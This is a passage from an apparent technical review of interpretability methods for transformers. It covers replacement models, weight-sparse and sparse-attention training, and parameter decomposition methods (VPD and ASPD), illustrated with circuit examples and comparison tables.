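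### Replacing a whole model's layers

OpenMOSS, the group that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents these models for Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 Lorsa units per attention layer and 64 active at each token. The attribution graphs with attention features that Lin and colleagues announced use these models. One unit in layer 27, which Neuronpedia labels "say 'replace'", promotes "replacement", "substitution" and the Chinese word for "replace".

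The release doesn't report how closely the combined substitutes reproduce Qwen3-1.7B. This matters because small errors in each layer can add up when a substitute takes over the whole model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a circuit found with transcoders may miss part of the original mechanism, since transcoders only approximate the MLPs. Replacing attention as well adds another approximation.

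### Training with almost no connections

Retraining avoids this problem, because the model that researchers interpret is the one that produces the output. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

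The zeros also give individual query, key and value channels a meaning they lack in ordinary heads, because almost any change of coordinates inside a head would fill in the zeros. Only reordering or rescaling the channels reliably preserves the zeros.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP layer computes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, each in one channel. At the end of the string, the query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the output. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its MLP neurons and attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues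 think one could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head with a query close to zero attends equally to all tokens and averages a value that marks opening brackets. A later head uses this average as its query, and writes "close two brackets" only if the resulting attention score is higher than the attention sink's.

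This explanation predicts that the sparse model will fail to recognise nesting in long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.025 among 80. It does fail there, as do ordinary models of similar ability. As the explanation also predicts, an unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets.

In a third circuit, one head copies a variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a value. A later head uses the name as its query and key to retrieve the variable's type, set or string. This is K-composition, as in induction, but the circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels in total.

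Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their broader evidence comes from 20 small tasks, each a choice between two completions. They pruned each model to the smallest circuit that still performed the task, replacing everything else with its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. More complex tasks still involved neurons and channels with several roles.

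*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in these models are interpretable. This was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model used for comparison.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not yet been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

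### Removing attention edges after training

Starting from an ordinary model and reducing how often its tokens attend to one another takes less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. The gate for tokens $i$ and $j$ is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the gate is closed, the head moves no information from token $j$ to token $i$. Training minimises the number of open gates, or attention edges, while holding the prediction loss near a chosen target.

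| Model | Parameters | Tokens per text | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A loss increase of 0.02 raises perplexity by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 raises it by about 4%. OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. In GPT-2, the average head keeps fewer than ten edges in a 64-token text.

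Some of the deleted edges, such as those to attention sinks, probably did very little. The gates act after the softmax, so closing all of them lets a head do nothing.

The remaining circuits are simpler too. Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on a task. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, the remaining heads showed the usual induction pattern. Fewer components carried each edge in attribution graphs, which makes it possible to identify the heads responsible. But the weight matrices are still dense, so researchers have to use QK attribution to learn which features made a head attend to a token.

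### Values that act as detectors

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changes the values instead. In the simplest design, each value channel passes through a sigmoid:

$$v_j = \sigma(W_V x_j).$$

Each channel then gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far some property holds at a token. If the toy head had a channel for "is a name", equal to 1 at "Sally" and "Tom" and 0 at "visiting", its attention-weighted average would be 0.96, the share of attention that goes to names. The sigmoid acts on each channel separately, so mixing the channels would change the model. Training also encourages channels to be active in few contexts and to stay close to 0 or 1.

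Oskin first tried to make what each head writes correspond directly to words in the vocabulary. The values collapsed to constants because the heads could lower the loss by promoting common words. The successful designs restrict only the values and leave $W_O$ free.

In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62% of value channels became selective detectors, and the share was higher in deep layers. The designs performed about as well as an ordinary model on three benchmarks, though the one that applies the sigmoid to every head had higher perplexity on one of them. Oskin trained each model only once, so small differences mean little. Some combinations of ordinary and restricted heads failed to train.

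A selective channel doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning, and Oskin still finds channels with several meanings. The sigmoid also makes a head's write nonlinear in the features at the attended token, so OV attribution can no longer divide it exactly among those features. The queries and keys are unchanged, so the design doesn't help explain why a head attends where it does.

### Which model the explanation describes

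A substitute can match a layer's output while computing it differently. He and colleagues tested Lorsa units by removing their output and measuring the effect on the model's answer. This shows how the units' output affects the model, but not whether the same things determine where the units and the original heads attend. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* sets a stricter standard, under which changes to a substitute should have the same effects as changes to the original. A multi-token transcoder is less likely to misrepresent where the model attends, because it uses the original attention patterns, but it also explains less.

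Findings from retrained models may not apply to ordinary ones. The bracket errors are encouraging, since an explanation of a sparse model correctly predicted a weakness in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned maps, called bridges, between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models hold corresponding information, but training explicitly encouraged this, and the ordinary model could still compute the information differently.

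Whether this matters depends on which model people intend to use. Draye and colleagues' versions lose so little performance that a developer could deploy one in place of the original, and explaining the sparse model would then explain the model in use. Weight-sparse models are far too expensive for that. For a model already in use that nobody will retrain, a substitute is the more direct option, but its explanations need to be tested on the original.

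## Splitting weight matrices into basic operations

Parameter decomposition splits a model's own weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the original weights, and looks for the few parts that the model needs on any given input. It doesn't require a substitute model or a retrained one.

### Subcomponents

Each part is a rank-one matrix $u_c v_c^\top$, called a subcomponent. Given an input $x$, it computes the single number $v_c \cdot x$ and writes the direction $u_c$, scaled by that number. The full matrix is

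$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. In the toy head, $W_K$ might have one subcomponent that reads "previous token was Aunt" and another that reads "is a name".

Unlike the pieces of an SVD, subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rank. A matrix with 768 rows can therefore have 1,000 subcomponents if it responds to 1,000 features in superposition. Because of this freedom, infinitely many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, so the method needs other criteria to choose among them.

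Researchers have developed these criteria in three steps. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, looked for low-rank components that sum to the model's parameters, with only a few needed on each input. Each component covered all the weight matrices and took up as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition followed a few months later. It used rank-one subcomponents of single matrices and tested which ones an input needs by weakening the others at random, so it needed fewer computing resources and was less sensitive to its settings. Both papers focused on toy models. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to their four-layer language model. VPD also searches for the most damaging way to weaken the subcomponents that an input supposedly doesn't need.

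### Removing parts in any combination

VPD gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 0 means that removing some or all of the subcomponent at that token doesn't affect the model's output, and 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. A separate transformer predicts these values from the model's activations, including those at later tokens. This transformer's published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. The subcomponents are simple, but the rule for when each one matters is inside this larger network, which nobody has interpreted.

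To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1 .$$

If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on $r$. The leftover $\Delta$ always has importance 0. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every choice of $r$, which is much stricter than requiring this only when all the unimportant parts are removed together.

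To see why the stricter test is necessary, suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. A natural split has one subcomponent for each axis, $A$ and $B$, and the input $(1,1)$ needs both. One could also add a subcomponent $C$ that reads and writes only the diagonal direction, and cancel it with $\Delta = -C$. The parts still sum to the original matrix, but $C$ alone now seems to account for the output on $(1,1)$.

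| Parts kept | Output for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and Δ | (1, 1) |
| C only | (1, 1) |
| A, B and C | (2, 2) |
| B, C and Δ | (0, 1) |

Removing $A$, $B$ and $\Delta$ separately shows that the model needs them, even though removing them together suggests that it doesn't. Without testing separate removals, a decomposition could have a special subcomponent for every training text and reproduce the model perfectly, while revealing nothing about how it works.

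Nobody can try every combination of masks, so VPD tries random ones and also uses gradient ascent to search for the worst ones. This adversarial search can turn small amounts of noise into a large error. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each add a little noise to a logit, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The total is zero if the model keeps all of them or loses all of them, and random masks typically leave about 0.3. If the search removes only the negative ones, the total is 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want such noise to disqualify a decomposition, so when they evaluate one, they make the search use the same masks on a whole batch of texts, which lets it exploit only flaws that many texts share.

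Training combines five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks the search finds |
| Importance minimality | High importance values, so that each token needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many tokens |
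| Leftover size | A large Δ |

The frequency loss separates unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one subcomponent. Suppose a key subcomponent reads both "previous token was Aunt" ($v_1$) and "previous token was Uncle" ($v_2$). Splitting it in two leaves the matrix unchanged, because

$$u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top = u\,v_1^\top + u\,v_2^\top .$$

If each word comes up twice in a batch, the total importance is 4 whether one subcomponent handles both words or each word has its own, so the importance minimality loss is the same. The frequency loss is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent that is fully important at $n$ tokens. That gives 9.3 for the combined subcomponent and 6.3 in total for the two separate ones, so training favours the split.

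### Results on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 weight matrices of their 67-million-parameter model, apart from the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Training left only 9,972 in use, and the model needs about 205 of these to process an average token.

To see how much of the model these capture, the researchers measured prediction loss with different masks and without $\Delta$. They also looked up when the original model had reached the same loss during training.

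| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| All, with importances as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small gap in loss can correspond to a large share of the training run. With only the subcomponents that VPD marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. This is a respectable result for replacing every layer at once. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE gave a figure of 10%, although the two models' training runs may not be comparable.

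The decomposition does much worse when masks are chosen to do damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8, so some ways of removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents make the model far worse than guessing at random. The researchers expect that better training could make decompositions substantially more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

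They also compared VPD with transcoders on the model's MLP layers. With the same number of active units, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although VPD performed better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. VPD was also less prone to creating narrow units. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above). The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

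An intruder test measures how coherent the subcomponents are. A language model must pick out the one text on which a subcomponent is inactive from several on which it is active. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 counted as inactive.

### The attention score as a sum over subcomponent pairs

VPD treats the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for the keys. A query subcomponent therefore has one reading direction $v_c$ for the whole layer, but its writing direction has a separate part $u_c^{(h)}$ for each head. Leaving out $\Delta$, the matrices for head $h$ are

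$$W_Q^{(h)} = \sum_c u_c^{(h)} v_c^\top, \qquad W_K^{(h)} = \sum_d u_d^{(h)} v_d^\top ,$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $d$ over key subcomponents. Substituting these into the score, with the rotation $R_\tau$ for rotary position embeddings, gives

$$s^{(h)}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{c,d} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(v_d \cdot x_j)\; u_c^{(h)\top} R_\tau\, u_d^{(h)} .$$

Each term has the same form as in QK attribution, but the readings come from the query and key matrices themselves rather than from an SAE. The list of pairs is also short, at 720, because the second attention layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use.

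A single pair of query and key subcomponents can add to the attention scores of several heads. Suppose the query subcomponent reads "current token is Aunt" with strength 2 and the key subcomponent reads "previous token was Aunt" with strength 2. If the pair's weight, including the scaling, is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 2 to the first head's score and 0.4 to the second's.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that no query or key subcomponent in this layer belongs to one head alone. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence by itself that heads work together. The method also favours shared subcomponents, because if six heads all read the same direction, one shared subcomponent incurs a lower penalty than six separate ones. To find out whether heads share a behaviour, one has to examine what particular pairs of subcomponents do.

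### Three behaviours in one layer

The clearest case is attending to the previous token. In the second attention layer, the head that does this most strongly gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, and most of the other heads do it to some extent. The largest query subcomponent, q:316, and the largest key subcomponent, k:329, are important at 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, respectively. In several heads, their pair weight is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Neither subcomponent has to respond to particular text, because the dependence on distance comes from the rotation.

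Removing q:316 from the model sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent did not visibly change the average attention by distance. Because q:316 also pairs with other keys, the researchers ran a more specific test, subtracting only its term with k:329 from the scores. This eliminated attention to recent tokens on their example texts. The two tests are strong evidence that several heads share one mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

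The heads may share the mechanism to move more information. The parts of the previous token's vector that different heads read overlap no more than expected by chance. Together, heads with different value matrices could carry more of a token's vector than the 128 dimensions available to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak because most of the overlaps differ little from those of random matrices.

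The second behaviour also uses q:316, but with the key subcomponent k:119, which is important at 16% of tokens. These are mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, but also include words such as "the" and "and". Together, q:316 and k:119 direct attention to the previous boundary in the text. The range differs between heads, with one attending to boundaries many tokens back and others only to recent ones. The model could use this to track which bracket is open or whether the current token is inside a quotation, though the researchers haven't traced how later layers use the information.

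In the third behaviour, the query depends on the current token. The subcomponent q:308 responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", which link a subject to a description. It matches k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The match is strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent from the rest. This match lets the model distinguish "there is a problem" or "it seems likely" from "she is late".

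This example also shows why importance is useful alongside activation. In "she is", q:308 activates just as strongly on the verb, but its importance is usually zero because there is no earlier key that matches it, and a query can affect attention only through a matching key. The detector is also rather crude, since a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for this behaviour and the one involving boundaries comes from splitting up attention scores and inspecting examples, without ablations like those for the previous-token behaviour.

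### From "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To trace this prediction through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves it under random and adversarial masks. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent directly affects later ones.

The resulting graph has 150 subcomponents, with two main paths to "her". On one path, the first MLP layer turns the embedding of "princess" into a signal associated with women. In the last attention layer, a value subcomponent reads this signal and an output subcomponent writes the result at "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are active almost everywhere, so the model seems to fetch the information just because "princess" is the previous token. Removing the output subcomponent changes the model's top prediction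 to "his". On the other path, MLP layers detect the verb "lost" and raise the logits of pronouns that could follow it.

When the researchers dropped the requirement to withstand random and adversarial masks, they got a graph with only six subcomponents, nearly all from the same two paths. The table shows the model's probability of "her" when they keep each graph's subcomponents and mask the rest in different ways.

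| Graph | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The smaller graph predicts "her" more confidently than the full model and also works if "lady" replaces "princess", so it does very well by the usual standard for circuits. This is partly because the test removes all the parts of the model that would have favoured other words. If an adversary can put some of those parts back, the prediction fails. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking parts of a model. Their larger graph is more reliable but still incomplete, and they explain only a few of its 150 subcomponents.

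They repeated the analysis with "The prince lost", which the model continues with "his". Of the 150 subcomponents in the first graph, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those that detect the verb but not those that carry the signal for women. When the model processed the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents from the small prince graph, it predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the model's default and that "princess" overrides it.

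Another example shows composition between subcomponents. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">". The second attention layer moves information about the open bracket to "v", partly through general attention to recent tokens. In the third layer, this information helps activate query subcomponents used to find an opening bracket, which is an instance of Q-composition. Removing the relevant output subcomponents of the third layer at "v" lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but without the information about which kind.

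### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent performs one operation, changing its writing direction should change that operation and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent of an MLP output matrix that is active at the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with the direction for the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked and had only limited effects elsewhere.

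Fine-tuning small additions to the same matrix on 947 examples caused smaller side effects than the manual edit on every measure. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused smaller side effects on the surrounding text but larger ones on text in general. The researchers chose emoticons because the model has several subcomponents devoted to them. The edit shows that a subcomponent's reading and writing directions can have the expected meanings, but not that most subcomponents are this easy to change.

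### Tying subcomponents to activation features

VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output. In a deep model, the effect of changing one matrix passes through many later layers before reaching the output, which could make training difficult. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposes an alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which trains each matrix's subcomponents on that matrix's own output.

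ASPD learns an SAE of the residual stream and a set of subcomponents at the same time, with one subcomponent for each SAE feature. The feature acts as a switch:

$$\hat y = \sum_c \mathbb{1}[a_c > 0]\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c ,$$

where $a_c$ is the feature's activation and the bracket equals 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training penalises errors in the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream and differences between $\hat y$ and the true output $Wx$. About 32 features are active at each token. If a feature responds to names, its subcomponent contributes only at names, so the label for the feature also says when the subcomponent matters.

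This drops two of VPD's requirements. The subcomponents don't have to sum to $W$, and they don't have to be removable in any combination. In the copying example above, ASPD would accept subcomponent $C$ as an explanation of the input $(1,1)$. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because adding them to a closely related method, a transcoder trained on a single matrix, mostly made its results worse. They still think removability could be valuable, and they didn't test it on ASPD itself.

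The switches can also depend on information that isn't in a matrix's input. For an attention layer's output matrix, the SAE's input is the residual stream after the layer has written to it. The switch therefore partly depends on the output that the subcomponents are supposed to explain. It may be a good label for what a subcomponent writes, but it can't cause the subcomponent to act.

### ASPD against VPD

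Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The table gives scores on an intruder test with five texts, where guessing would score 0.20. The last column excludes importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq's team did.

| Model | ASPD | Single-matrix transcoder | VPD | VPD, low importances left out |
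|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents are hardly more coherent than random collections of text. They are also redundant. In Gemma, the sets of tokens that activate two VPD subcomponents overlap by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD.

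In the second comparison, Cao and colleagues edited the weights. They trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output, picked one of its features and found the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on it. They subtracted these from the matrix and measured how much of the total change in SAE features fell on the target. In Qwen, the target's share with ASPD was 6.7 times as large as when they removed random subcomponents. With VPD, it was 0.9 times as large, slightly worse than random. When they edited several features at once, the ratios were 11.1 for ASPD and 0.8 for VPD.

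The edits are less precise than these ratios suggest. For single features in Qwen, the target's share of the total change was 5.3% with ASPD and 2.0% with VPD. In Gemma, the shares were 1.3% and 0.4%. These shares are large for one feature out of 36,864, but at least 94% of the change still affected other features.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The team that ran it also designed ASPD, and used the same VPD loss weights for all three models, although VPD is sensitive to the balance between losses. Automatically adjusting the sparsity penalty didn't improve VPD's scores, but changing other settings might have. Testing one matrix at a time may also put VPD at a disadvantage, because a large model can often do without much of a single matrix, which leaves VPD with little information about which parts matter. Bushnaq's team instead masked many matrices together.

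VPD does better on small models. On its own four-layer model, its subcomponents did about as well as transcoder features in the intruder test. In GPT-2 Small, it nearly matches the single-matrix transcoder when low importances are ignored. The comparison therefore shows that VPD, roughly as published, doesn't yet work on matrices from models with billions of parameters, but not that its criteria are wrong. On those larger matrices, ASPD is better than VPD at finding subcomponents that people can label. However, the simpler transcoder scored slightly higher than ASPD on Qwen, and an intruder test doesn't measure whether a model uses the subcomponents.

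### The indirect object circuit in subcomponents

Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to split each of GPT-2 Small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 subcomponents, and looked for the indirect object circuit on a single version of the sentence about Mary and John. In several heads whose roles were already known, they found the pairs of query and key subcomponents that contribute most to the attention score.

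| Head | Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | "John" | "John" |
| Induction head 5.5 | names | token after a name |
| Inhibition head 8.6 | prepositions | names and pronouns, more strongly when repeated |
| Mover head 9.6 | prepositions and verbs connected to a person | names |

Deleting these subcomponents from the weights suppressed the corresponding attention in each head. Output subcomponents of the duplicate-token and induction heads were also among the strongest inputs to the inhibition head's values, which matches the known circuit. This is a good result for a method that used no information about the circuit. But the researchers used the published description to decide which heads and positions to examine, so they haven't shown that someone could find the circuit with ASPD alone.

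The account also leaves out the positional signal that earlier work found most important. Merullo and colleagues showed that the inhibition heads send the mover head the position of the name to avoid, whatever the names are. ASPD instead labels the inhibition head's main output subcomponents as promoting male or female pronouns, suppressing certain names and predicting that a name comes next. In the mover head, the most influential value subcomponent responds to women, and the researchers found none specific to "Mary". That could explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not how it distinguishes between two women's names. Similarly, the induction head's key is described as "token after a name", which doesn't specify the name. Cao and colleagues suggest that using more subcomponents per matrix might make them more specific.

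### Real operations or useful descriptions

There are two reasons to think that VPD's subcomponents are the model's real operations. First, every combination of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original weights, so VPD can't explain a matrix with a computation that the architecture doesn't allow. A transcoder, by contrast, adds a wide layer that the original model doesn't have. Second, the number of subcomponents in use stays roughly constant when more are available. If VPD divided the weights as finely as it could, that number should have grown.

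But some choices come from the method. The combined subcomponent for "Aunt" and "Uncle" describes the same matrix as the two separate ones, and both versions can pass the removal test. Only the frequency loss distinguishes them, and it is lower for the separate ones. Someone who wanted to know whether the model treats the two words alike might reasonably prefer the combined version. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their losses are the best choice, and that the field has no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

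An operation that needs several dimensions may also have no unique split into rank-one subcomponents. The heads that detect the end of a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare two curves, which in the simplified version means rotating a circle. Rotating a plane takes two rank-one subcomponents, which can read from any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane. If the inputs are spread evenly around the circle, no pair is better than another, so the choice of individual subcomponents would be arbitrary even though the plane is a fact about the model. VPD can group subcomponents into larger components afterwards, though Bushnaq's team rarely did so because most subcomponents were interpretable without it.

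One motive for splitting the weights was to separate a model's real connections from accidental ones that arise because features overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition does this in a setting where the accidental connections are known. They also note that outside researchers have not yet audited the results. The comparison by Cao and colleagues partly fills that gap, but on different models. It doesn't report whether VPD and ASPD find the same subcomponents in the same matrix, which would be more informative than their separate scores.

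For now, a subcomponent is best regarded as part of one of several valid ways to divide up a matrix, unless an intervention supports a more specific claim. An intervention does support the pairing of q:316 with k:329, since removing its term changes attention in several heads as its description predicts. Most of the other 9,970 subcomponents in use have only a label based on the texts that activate them. The adversarial results also show that the model sometimes depends on subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant.
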